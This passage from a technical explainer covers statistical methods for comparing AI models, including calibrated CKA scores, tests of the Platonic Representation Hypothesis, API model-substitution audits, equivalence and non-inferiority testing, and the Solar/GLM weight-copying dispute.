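4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random orders, K times in all. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200.
5. Count the shuffled maxima that are at least as high as T, add one, and divide by K + 1. The result is the p-value.
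6. Sort T and the K shuffled maxima from lowest to highest. The value at position 0.95 × (K + 1), rounded up, is the threshold τ. The calibrated score is (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if T is below τ.

If the two models have no relationship, the true order of the inputs is one more random order, so T is equally likely to take any place in the sorted list. T therefore exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time, regardless of the similarity measure or the number of layers. With 500 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002.

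Step 2 uses the same shuffled order for all layers so that neighbouring layers of B still resemble each other. Shuffling each layer separately would break that resemblance. The layer pairs would then behave like a larger number of independent comparisons, and the threshold would usually be too high.

In the example with independent normal scores, the threshold is about 0.168 for two 12-layer models (144 layer pairs) and 0.178 for two 32-layer models (1,024 pairs). A best match of 0.17 is therefore weak evidence of a relationship between the 12-layer models and no evidence of one between the 32-layer models.

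Step 6 also corrects the inflation from width, at least in simple cases. For models with 1,024 features and a true value of 0.25, the table gives a CKA of 0.625 before rounding, and the baseline, or average chance score, is 0.50. Subtracting the baseline and rescaling gives (0.625 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.25, the true value. The actual method subtracts the threshold, which is slightly higher than the baseline, so its result is slightly lower.

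The shuffle in this test breaks the correspondence between inputs. Tests for common ancestry may instead shuffle a network's hidden units, and tests that compare outputs may shuffle the labels showing which model produced each sample. Each shuffle tests a different null hypothesis.

### Correcting each layer pair separately

Calibrating each layer pair separately and then reporting the highest calibrated score removes the inflation from width but leaves most of the inflation from the search. In the example, the 5% threshold for a single layer pair is 0.133. Among 1,024 unrelated layer pairs, about 51 will exceed it by chance, so the highest calibrated score is almost certain to be positive. That score averages about 0.037 for 1,024 layer pairs and 0.023 for 144, so deeper models still appear more similar.

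Gröger and colleagues confirmed this with artificial models whose layers contained only random numbers. As they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128, the highest CKA rose, and so did the highest of the separately calibrated scores. When they calibrated the maximum itself, the score did not depend on depth. In general, the shuffled analysis has to include every choice made in the real one. Statisticians have used this approach for the maximum of many tests since the early 1990s, and it works equally well for other summaries, such as the average of the ten best layer pairs.

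A study that tests many model pairs also has to correct for the number of pairs. Gröger and colleagues do this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among the pairs a study reports as related. Someone who picks the most similar of several possible teachers needs to correct for that choice too.

### Do larger models converge?

The correction matters most for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a well-known claim about AI models in general that Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024. It holds that neural networks become more alike as they become more capable, even if one learns from pictures and another from text, and that capable models are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's view that the things people perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms. *The Concept of Representation in ML*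 (2026) objects that even real convergence between models would not establish that there is a single underlying reality, but whether the models do converge is a question of measurement.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the original experiment with their correction. They used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and paired each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models, for 204 pairs. The number of features per layer ranged from about a fifth to eight times the number of inputs, so chance levels could differ greatly between pairs. For each pair, they took the highest score over all layer pairs, then measured how strongly this score correlated with the language model's capability.

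| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw score | Correlation with capability, calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They concluded that models converge in which inputs they place near each other, but not in the overall geometry of their representations. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, because Aristotle, Plato's student, wrote about things that exist only in relation to others. This claim is weaker than the Platonic one, since models with the same geometry would also place the same inputs near each other.

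The table supports part of this. Nearest-neighbour overlap has the same low baseline for every layer pair, so calibration could hardly have changed its trend, and width or depth clearly did not produce that trend. For linear CKA, a correlation of 0.45 is much weaker than 0.86 but not zero. This weakening also damages the original hypothesis less than it may seem to, because Huh and colleagues relied mainly on nearest neighbours. They had reported only "a very weak trend of alignment" with CKA, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out.

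### How fine the agreement is

When k = 10, an input's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 inputs are the nearest 1%. In such a small collection, the closest match to a picture of a car may be any other vehicle, so two models can choose the same match without agreeing on much detail. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by searching for neighbours in much larger collections. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap at k = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 inputs to 0.008 with 15 million. When k grew in proportion to the collection, so that the neighbours were always the nearest 1%, the overlap stayed stable.

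The lower overlap is still far above chance, which at that size is less than one in a million. Pairs of language models, and pairs of vision models, kept a strong overlap in equally large collections, so the fall reflects a real difference in how vision and language models arrange similar inputs. In a collection of one million, language models that were better at predicting text no longer had a clearly higher overlap with the vision model at k = 10, though they still did when k was 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the agreement that survives calibration is about broad categories, and that calling it "local" is misleading.

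Shi and colleagues found the same pattern with photographs and captions. As the number of images rose from 256 to 16,384, the typical overlap between vision and language models at k = 10 fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Between language models that differed only in their random initialisation and the order of their training data, the overlap hardly changed. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall at least partly to scale, because with more inputs the ten nearest neighbours lie closer together and the measure depends on finer distinctions. This is compatible with what Koepke and colleagues found. A nearest-neighbour score is therefore hard to interpret as evidence of equivalence without both k and the number of inputs, and repeating the test on a larger collection is an easy way to check whether two models agree only roughly.

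In a September 2026 follow-up, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues dispute the word "local" for a different reason. They point out that nearest-neighbour overlap looks only at close neighbours and ignores distances, while CKA looks at the whole collection and depends on distances. To separate these two differences, they used a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores distances. They built each model's minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all inputs with the smallest total length, and counted how many links the two models' trees share.

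They applied this measure to the same 204 pairs of models, with the same calibration and 500 shuffles. Tree overlap generally rose with model size, much as nearest-neighbour overlap did, and the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs. You and colleagues conclude that models converge both locally and globally in which inputs are related, but not in the distances between those inputs.

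The first conclusion is doubtful because the two measures overlap so much. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Across 136 pairs of models, Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 85% of a typical tree and about 88% of the links that two models' trees share. The correlation of 0.968 is therefore largely what one would expect from this overlap. The remaining links, which join separate groups of neighbours, agree more often than chance in almost all pairs of models. But Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement increases with model size, so global convergence of this kind remains unproven.

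For the second conclusion, You and colleagues weighted each shared link by how closely its length matches in the two models. Under their loosest setting, a link that is 10% longer in one model than in the other counts for 0.91. Under the next two settings, it counts for 0.39 and almost nothing. Under the three settings, the average calibrated overlap of nearest neighbours fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of its unweighted value, and the trees' overlap fell almost identically. The method makes such a fall inevitable, and these percentages are roughly what one would get if shared links typically differed in length by about a sixth, which is not a large disagreement. The better evidence is that larger models' tendency to score higher also weakened as the requirement grew stricter, for both neighbours and trees.

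### When calibration changes the order of models

Shi and colleagues also question whether calibration is a fair test of CKA. The threshold comes from the highest score after each shuffle, which usually belongs to the layer pair with the highest chance level. If the highest score with the true order belongs to a different layer pair, calibration subtracts the chance level of one pair from the score of another.

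For example, suppose the best layer pair of two small models has a CKA of 0.40 and the threshold is 0.10. The calibrated score is 0.30/0.90, or 0.33. In two larger models, the best layer pair has a CKA of 0.45 and the same chance level, but another layer with a high effective dimension raises the threshold to 0.25. The calibrated score is now 0.20/0.75, or 0.27. The larger models get a lower score even though their best layer pair has a higher CKA and the same chance level.

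To test whether this happens in practice, Shi and colleagues measured CKA between each of four families of language models and the same 17 vision models. The table gives the average rank correlation between model size and the highest CKA.

| Family | Raw maximum | Calibrated maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

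The trend disappeared or reversed in the families where the largest baseline grew at least as fast as the raw score, and remained in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster. Shi and colleagues' explanation is convincing because they had predicted the thresholds for the last three families from each model's features alone, before comparing any of the new models with each other. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

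They tested only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. Calibrating each LLaMA-1 layer pair before taking the maximum should have avoided the mismatch, but it also reversed the trend, to −0.88, which they had not expected. The results also depend on how researchers prepare the representations. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, both CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap rise with model size if researchers first cap extreme activations, as the original study did, but fall without the cap. Capping can therefore reverse the trend in nearest-neighbour overlap, which calibration leaves almost unchanged.

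The two teams also disagree about debiased CKA. Calibration reduced its correlation with capability from 0.65 to −0.01 in the study by Gröger and colleagues, but changed its trend by at most 0.06 in the study by Shi and colleagues. One team calculated the trend across all pairs and the other within each family, which may account for some of the difference. But Shi and colleagues prove a formula that gives the debiased CKA of a single layer pair a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.0014 when the 1,024 inputs are in random order. Calibration should subtract very little, so the fall to −0.01 is hard to explain.

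The permutation test is still valid. Its p-value has the stated error rate because the real and shuffled analyses take the maximum in the same way. However, calibrated scores become unreliable for ranking pairs of models with different baselines. Researchers who want such a ranking can choose the layers before seeing any scores, or use a measure with the same baseline for every layer pair, such as nearest-neighbour overlap.

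### What it means to reject "no relationship"

The permutation test assumes that the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that if the models had no relationship, any pairing of A's inputs with B's would be as likely as the true one. This assumption fails when inputs come in groups, as in a test set that might consist of 1,000 passages from 20 books. If each model places passages from the same book close together, their scores will be high even if they have nothing else in common. Shuffling all the passages destroys this grouping and makes the threshold too low. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles instead. Shuffling passages only within each book tests whether the models arrange the passages of a book similarly, and exchanging whole books tests whether they arrange the books similarly relative to each other.

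Even with suitable inputs, the null hypothesis is very easy to reject. In the re-analysis by Gröger and colleagues, all 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model had p-values below 0.05 for both CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap, and most had the lowest value possible with 500 shuffles. The models in each pair differ in architecture, training data and input type, so nobody would call them equivalent. Two language models trained on English text are bound to be related in this sense, so a tiny p-value for such a pair is not evidence that one derives from the other or could replace it.

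An auditor who suspects that two models share an ancestor needs a null baseline made from the scores of models that different developers trained separately on similar data. Shuffling the inputs cannot provide this baseline because shuffling removes the similarity common to all competent models as well as any similarity specific to the pair.

A calibrated score of zero means only that the best match did not stand out from chance on these inputs with this measure. The version of CKA that counts only extremely close inputs gave calibrated scores of about zero, which Gröger and colleagues take as a sign that local distances differ between models. But this version makes nearly all representations look the same, so it may be unable to detect a similarity that exists.

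Calibration also corrects only the bottom of the scale. A score of 1 still requires a perfect match, which separately trained models almost never reach, so a calibrated score of 0.5 does not mean that two models are halfway to being equivalent. Koepke and colleagues use a more realistic upper reference, the measured similarity between two good models of the same kind. On photographs with detailed captions, CKA between vision and language models reached 83 to 92% of the level between vision models, while RSA reached only 51 to 58%. CKA alone would make a vision model and a language model look almost as similar as two vision models, because the two kinds of model agree in the few high-variance directions that dominate CKA. They agree much less in the order of all distances, which determines RSA.

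## Testing outputs for difference and for equivalence

Comparisons of outputs need a null baseline as much as comparisons of representations do. If two models each answer 90% of test questions correctly and their errors are independent, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the questions and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they match in correctness on 82%. If each model is right half the time, they match on 50%. Raw agreement therefore tends to rise as models improve, even if their mistakes are unrelated.

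### Agreement beyond chance

Error consistency, a measure that researchers designed for comparing image classifiers with people, corrects for this:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two models with 90% accuracy that match in correctness on 91% of questions have a chance-corrected agreement of (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5, where 0.82 is the agreement expected by chance. Two models with 50% accuracy and the same 91% match score 0.82, because the agreement expected by chance is only 0.5.

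Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, object that error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement and ignores how confident the models are. Their symmetric measure for multiple-choice questions, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), keeps the formula but changes both terms. Observed agreement becomes the average over questions of

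Σ p₁(o) p₂(o), with the sum running over the answer options o.

This is the probability that the models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If every question has k options and p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct one, chance agreement is

p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂)/(k − 1).

A CAPA of zero means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and even models with identical output distributions can score zero. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.9 on every four-option question and splits the rest evenly. If it is compared with an exact copy of itself, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 0.813, so CAPA is 0. Counting only each model's top choice avoids this problem but discards information about confidence.

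A high CAPA is not strong evidence of equivalence either. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so two strong models from different developers can easily exceed the level expected from independent errors. The null baseline for a suspected link between two models should therefore come from other pairs of similar ability. Using a third model to judge whether two models perform equally well can also bias the comparison, because all nine judge models in the study gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjustment for accuracy.

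### Model Equality Testing

Many users can reach a model only through an API, a service that runs the model on the provider's computers and returns its replies. A provider can cut costs by quantizing the model (storing its weights with fewer bits) or by serving a cheaper model under the same name. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) test for such changes by comparing a sample of text from the API with a sample from a trusted reference copy. The null hypothesis is that the two have the same output distribution on a chosen set of prompts.

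The auditor collects several replies to each prompt from both sources. For every two replies to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which they have the same token or character. It then computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is

average match within the reference + average match within the API − 2 × average match between them.

If the reference's replies match each other at 16% of positions, the API's at 18%, and replies from different sources at 14%, the MMD is 0.16 + 0.18 − 2 × 0.14 = 0.06. The MMD is zero on average when the two distributions are identical. The auditor can get a p-value from a permutation test, which shuffles the labels showing which source each reply came from. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues instead drew both samples from the reference model 1,000 times to see how high the MMD goes by chance. They found the same trends with the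 permutation test.

A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized or watermarked versions of five models (watermarking alters a model to leave a statistical trace in its text). Commercial APIs often return only text, not tokens, so the test must compare characters, which is harder. The table gives the test's power when it compares characters and another model or version replaces Llama-3.1 8B.

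| Substitute | Power |
|---|---|
| 4-bit version (nf4) | 1.00 |
| OLMo 7B or GPT-4o mini | 1.00 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.75 |
| Watermarked version | 0.32 |
| 8-bit version (int8) | 0.07 |

The test wrongly flags an honest copy 5% of the time, so a power of 7% means it hardly distinguishes the 8-bit version from the original.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints, each a single model offered by a single provider. They flagged an endpoint only if its replies differed from those of both the full-precision and 16-bit versions of the model. Eleven failed. The MMD between Perplexity's Llama-3 8B and the reference was 0.03, about the same as for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. A failure does not show why the replies differ or whether they are worse.

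### More sensitive tests and honest variation

Later audits tried to detect smaller changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send an API the letter "x", request one token, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so they average them over repeated requests and use a permutation test to compare two periods or two APIs. On 290 altered versions of five small models, the test statistic was higher for an altered model than for an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for Model Equality Testing and 50% for guessing. Their method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

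Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed any of them. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to such APIs, return log-probabilities. The method also reacts to changes in hardware and software, so a significant result does not necessarily mean that anyone replaced the model.

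Honest providers choose their own sampling settings and hidden instructions, which also alter the text. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tests whether the replies fit any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and scores how improbable each reply is under that model, in standard deviations above the expected level. Adjusting for temperature, which controls how random the replies are, removes shifts that affect the whole batch. The audit then counts the replies that still score above 3. To set the threshold for this count, it simulates honest audits under each configuration, finds the 95th percentile of the count for each, and uses the highest. Adding a configuration can raise this threshold but never lower it, so tolerating more honest variation makes cheating harder to detect.

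With 200 requests, the audit wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute model answered 10% of the requests, the audit's power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, the substitute was an older version of the advertised model. Power in that setting was zero, and doubling the number of requests did not help.

*API-TAIL* also recalibrated two earlier tests, Model Equality Testing and the test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), to accept the same range of honest configurations. The second was meant to catch providers that replace only some of the replies. Both tests had zero power against 10% substitution in the settings compared, so finding no difference with either would not have been evidence against such substitution.

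*KBF* (2026), which uses the limits of a model's knowledge as its fingerprint, reports detecting all 155 substitutions and rejecting none of 16 honest controls. But 16 controls are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A test that wrongly rejects 17% of honest endpoints would pass all 16 about one time in twenty.

### Why a pass does not establish equivalence

A test for difference assumes that the models are the same and rejects that assumption only if the evidence is strong enough. A non-significant result can therefore mean that the models are alike, that the sample was too small, or that the prompts did not reveal the difference.

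An audit of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, illustrates the last possibility. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 endpoints from three such services and found that 11 had the fingerprint of a model other than the one advertised. On a set of competition mathematics questions, Model Equality Testing found no significant difference between the official Gemini-2.5-flash and any of the three services' versions. However, on medical questions, the official model scored 83.8% and the three services averaged 37%. The test did find a significant difference for all three on a set of harmful requests. In a separate check, it missed 18.67% of known substitutions, and the researchers warn that passing the test does not certify that a service is honest.

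A test that allows for small differences can still fail to establish equivalence. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) lets the auditor set a tolerance ε for changes in a scored behaviour, such as how toxic the replies are. The test works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis that the change is at most ε. The auditor starts with a stake of 1, and each batch of replies multiplies it by a factor that is larger when the two models' scores are easier to tell apart. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the auditor can check the result after every batch without raising the rate of false alarms. This suits continuous monitoring, but because the null hypothesis is that the change is within the tolerance, an audit that ends without an alarm has not shown that it is.

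### Equivalence and non-inferiority

Unlike a difference test, an equivalence test presumes that the models differ by enough to matter. The evaluator first sets an equivalence margin m, the largest difference that is too small to matter. Let Δ be the old model's score minus the new model's, so a positive Δ means the new model scored lower.

| Test | Null hypothesis | What rejecting it establishes |
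|---|---|---|
| Difference | Δ = 0 | The scores differ |
| Equivalence | Δ ≤ −m or Δ ≥ m | The scores differ by less than m |
| Non-inferiority | Δ ≥ m | Any loss is smaller than m |

The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss of m or more and one for a gain of m or more. At the 5% level, the models pass if the 90% confidence interval for Δ lies between −m and m. A non-inferiority test uses only the test for a loss, so the models pass if the one-sided 95% upper bound on the loss is below m. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends the two-sided 95% interval for both equivalence and non-inferiority, which is slightly stricter.

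Swapping the two models doesn't affect an equivalence test with a symmetric margin, but it changes the hypothesis in a non-inferiority test. This makes the non-inferiority test suitable for claims that an update preserved something. A small sample widens the confidence interval, making equivalence or non-inferiority harder to establish but a finding of "no significant difference" more likely in a test for difference.

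### A refusal rate that falls from 95% to 93%

Suppose an old model refuses 95% of a sample of harmful requests and its successor refuses 93%. If each model gets its own random sample of n prompts, the standard error of the 2-point loss is

√[(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.07)/n].

For n = 300, the standard error is 1.94 points, and the 95% interval is 2 ± 1.96 × 1.94, or about −1.8 to 5.8 points. The table gives the results for larger samples with the same refusal rates, and for a non-inferiority margin of 3 points.

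| Prompts per model | 95% interval for the loss (points) | One-sided upper bound | Significant loss? | Loss shown to be under 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | −1.8 to 5.8 | 5.2 | No | No |
| 2,000 | 0.5 to 3.5 | 3.2 | Yes | No |
| 5,000 | 1.1 to 2.9 | 2.8 | Yes | Yes |

With 300 prompts, an evaluator could truthfully report no significant change in the refusal rate, even though the data are compatible with a loss of more than 5 points. With 5,000 prompts, the loss is highly statistically significant, but the new model still passes the non-inferiority test because the loss is smaller than the margin.

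The margin determines whether the pass is reassuring. When refusals fall from 95% to 93%, the model complies with 7% of harmful requests instead of 5%, a 40% increase. A 3-point margin would allow compliance to rise to 8%. With a 1-point margin, testing on the same 5,000 prompts would have shown that the loss exceeds the margin.

Passing also takes more data than the table suggests, because the observed loss varies from sample to sample. If the true loss is 2 points, an evaluator needs about 7,000 prompts per model for an 80% chance of passing with a 3-point margin.

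Giving both models the same prompts usually reduces the number of prompts needed. The uncertainty then depends on the rate of flips, which are prompts where the two models' verdicts differ. If the new model stops refusing 3% of the prompts and starts refusing another 1%, the loss is still 2 points. But the upper bound on the loss would fall below 3 points with about 1,070 shared prompts, compared with about 3,050 prompts per model in separate samples.

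### Margins in practice

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, works out the number of shared test items for models whose true scores are equal. If d is the share of items on which one model is right and the other wrong, an equivalence test at the 5% level with 80% power needs about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d/m².

Halving the margin therefore quadruples the number of items required. On MMLU, a common test of knowledge, a compressed model and its original typically differ in correctness on 14% of items, so a 2-point margin requires 2,164 items and a 1-point margin requires 8,656. Both numbers are minimums, because any true difference in accuracy between the models leaves less of the margin for sampling error.

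Singh applied both kinds of test to 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. At a margin of 2 points, 121 passed the equivalence test and 390 showed a significant difference, including 11 that did both. The other 1,207 (71%) did neither, so they were inconclusive.

Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. The main problem was that none had stated a margin in advance, meaning how large a difference would count as a failure. Of the 11 claims that reported enough detail to check, ten had enough items for a 2-point margin, based on Singh's estimates of how often the models disagreed. No source released the item-by-item results that others would need to run the test.

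A good margin is based on something users care about. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points, less than the smallest gain (5.2 points) from moving to a model more than twice as large. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, uses 10 points when comparing each model's scores in the two languages. Four models had significant gaps of up to 4.8 points and still counted as equivalent. A 10-point margin is reasonable for a benchmark whose difficulty levels have the same tolerance, but it would be very loose for a safety property.

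*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin that the data would support instead of choosing one. In the refusal example, this would be about 5.2 points with 300 prompts and 2.8 with 5,000. Readers can compare this margin with their own standard, but it cannot itself be the standard, because every data set passes at some margin.

### The best distinguisher

A margin on one score covers only what that score measures. Two models could refuse equally often but differ in tone, formatting or which requests they refuse. A broader approach is to test whether anyone could tell from the replies which model wrote them.

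Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, borrows this idea from cryptography. A hidden coin toss decides whether a distinguisher, which can be any procedure for telling the models apart, receives replies from the teacher or the student. Its distinguishing advantage is

|probability of a correct guess − 1/2|,

which is 0 for guessing and 0.5 for perfect identification. The student is indistinguishable from the teacher up to ε if no distinguisher in a stated class has an advantage above ε. The claim holds only for a given distribution of prompts, number of queries and amount of computation.

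This definition takes a maximum over distinguishers, so each additional distinguisher is another chance to find a difference and makes an equivalence claim harder to support. A best-match score has the opposite effect, because adding layers or possible teachers gives more chances to find a match.

Hasan tested the idea on 5,000 prompts in ten categories, including coding, summarising, ambiguous requests and safety. Small Qwen and Llama models (the students) were each trained on replies to 4,000 of the prompts from a larger model in the same family (the teacher), and the other 1,000 prompts were kept for testing. The average similarity in meaning between student and teacher replies rose from 0.788 before training to 0.862 afterwards for Qwen, and from 0.814 to 0.874 for Llama.

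Two of the distinguishers were classifiers built on the language models DistilBERT and RoBERTa, and were given a prompt and one reply. A third, used only for Qwen, was a Llama model that was given both replies to a prompt and had to pick the teacher's. The table gives their advantages.

| Distinguisher | Qwen, before distillation | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
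| DistilBERT | 0.278 | 0.098 | 0.149 | 0.045 |
| RoBERTa | 0.084 | 0.053 | 0.157 | 0.001 |
| Llama judge | 0.158 | 0.081 | – | – |

Distillation made the students harder to identify, but the result depends heavily on the distinguisher. RoBERTa's accuracy on the distilled Llama student was 49.9%, which on its own would suggest a perfect imitation. DistilBERT's accuracy on the same task was 54.5%. Hasan's definition uses the higher advantage, so the measured value is 0.045 for Llama and 0.098 for Qwen.

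The judge's figures cover only the prompts on which it chose the same reply in both orders, because Hasan discarded the rest. The remaining prompts were 64% of the total before distillation and 53% after. Counting each discarded prompt as a 50/50 choice lowers the advantages to 0.102 before distillation and 0.043 after.

A distinguisher with even a small advantage can identify a model if it sees enough replies. This judge was right on 58.1% of pairs for the distilled student. If its errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 pairs would pick out the teacher about 95% of the time. A value of ε therefore can't be interpreted without the number of queries.

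All of these results are lower limits on what a better distinguisher could achieve. A distinguisher that sees only the prompt, and not the reply, would have an advantage of zero for any two models, however different. Hasan used such a distinguisher as a control, and concedes that stronger classifiers, human experts or prompts chosen to expose differences might reveal more. A low advantage is good evidence of equivalence only if the same distinguishers have already detected differences of the size that matters, for instance between the original model and a copy deliberately altered by that amount.

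Testing many distinguishers also makes it more likely that an exact copy will fail a strict limit by chance. If twenty distinguishers each guessed at random on 1,000 replies, the highest observed advantage would be about 0.03. Comparing the teacher with a second sample of its own replies would give the null baseline. To support a claim of equivalence, the upper confidence bound on the highest advantage must be below ε, but Hasan reports no confidence intervals.

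## Claims that one model's weights come from another

On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the startup Sionic AI, publicly claimed that the South Korean company Upstage had made Solar Open 100B by copying and fine-tuning GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model from Zhipu AI. Ko based the claim on a similarity score of about 0.99 between the two models' weights. Upstage had unveiled Solar two days earlier as its entry in a government project to build independent national models. According to KoreaTechDesk, the project judges originality by technical evidence, such as random initial weights and a complete training record.

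### The score behind the accusation

Ko's evidence came from LayerNorm, a step that rescales a representation before the next part of the network uses it. Its weights are a list of multipliers, one for each number in the representation, and Solar and GLM both have 4,096 in each list. Ko compared the lists by cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 if one list is a scaled copy of the other.

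The next day, Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, presented training logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages of training) at a public session. Kim argued that LayerNorm weights are naturally similar in independent models, Digital Today reported. Upstage had also repeated the comparison with the Pearson correlation and found no match, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*. Within a day, Ko apologised and accepted that the cosine similarity of layer values is not enough to conclude that two models share weights, as quoted in Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention*.

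Ko's company, Sionic AI, then published a revised analysis, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. It subtracts each list's mean before calculating the cosine, which gives the Pearson correlation. It also compares two other models: Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, which has no known link to Solar or GLM, and INTELLECT-3, which Prime Intellect fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air.

| Pair | Raw cosine, best layer | After centring |
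|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Solar and Phi | 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| GLM and Phi | 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The Phi comparisons supply the null baseline that the accusation lacked. A raw cosine of 0.99 is what unrelated models get.

Reports of the dispute give different scores for Solar and GLM. The 0.99 is the raw cosine at the best of 47 layers, and the average over those layers is 0.95. KoreaTechDesk and Venture Square both put the original figure at 96.8%, without specifying which layers it covers. The same objection applies to all of these scores because they are all raw cosines. The average for mismatched layers, such as layer 10 of Solar and layer 30 of GLM, is 0.94, almost as high as for matched ones. The repository must contain an error, because it gives a standard deviation of 0.0012 across the matched layers, but a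 single layer at 0.99 would raise this to at least 0.0059.

### Why unrelated lists score 0.96

LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and stay mostly positive during training. Two lists of positive numbers point in roughly the same direction even if their ups and downs have nothing in common. Suppose that each list has d independent entries with mean m and standard deviation s. The dot product of two unrelated lists is then about dm², and the squared length of each is about d(m² + s²), so

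expected cosine ≈ m² / (m² + s²).

With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected cosine is 0.25/0.26, or about 0.96. With 4,096 entries, the actual cosine varies little by chance. If the standard deviation is a tenth of the mean, the expected cosine rises to 0.99.

If the entries have a Pearson correlation of r, the numerator becomes m² + rs². In the first example, the cosine can therefore range only from 0.92 for exactly opposite patterns (r = −1) to 1.00 for identical ones (r = 1), with unrelated patterns (r = 0) at 0.96. The mean and standard deviation affect the cosine only through their ratio, so two models' weights can differ in size and still have a high cosine. Solar's weights average about 0.3 to 0.4 and GLM's about 1.

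A permutation test would have exposed the problem. Shuffling the entries of one list destroys any correspondence between the models but doesn't change that list's mean or standard deviation, so the raw cosine of an unrelated pair stays at about 0.96. Subtracting this chance level and rescaling, as for other calibrated scores, gives (cosine − 0.96)/(1 − 0.96), which in this example equals r before rounding. Centring and calibrating therefore make the same correction. Sionic AI cites a separate repository that uses a shuffle test to check the centred result.

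### Other evidence about Solar

The centred score removes the evidence for copying but does not prove independence. INTELLECT-3 is the only known derivative in the comparison, and its training barely changed most of its LayerNorm weights. Fewer than 10% of the values differ from GLM's in layer 13 and beyond. A derivative trained much more might have a lower score. Sionic AI itself concludes that LayerNorm alone cannot decide the question.

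LayerNorm is also a tiny part of the model. Solar has 48 layers with two lists of LayerNorm weights each, or about 393,000 weights out of 102.6 billion, which matches Upstage's figure of 0.0004%. Sionic AI's figure of under 0.0002% counts only one list per layer. KoreaTechDesk describes the 0.0004% as the share of weights that matched, but it is the share that was compared. Kim said the figure shows that the other 99.9996% is completely different, which is also wrong, because comparing LayerNorm weights provides no information about the rest.

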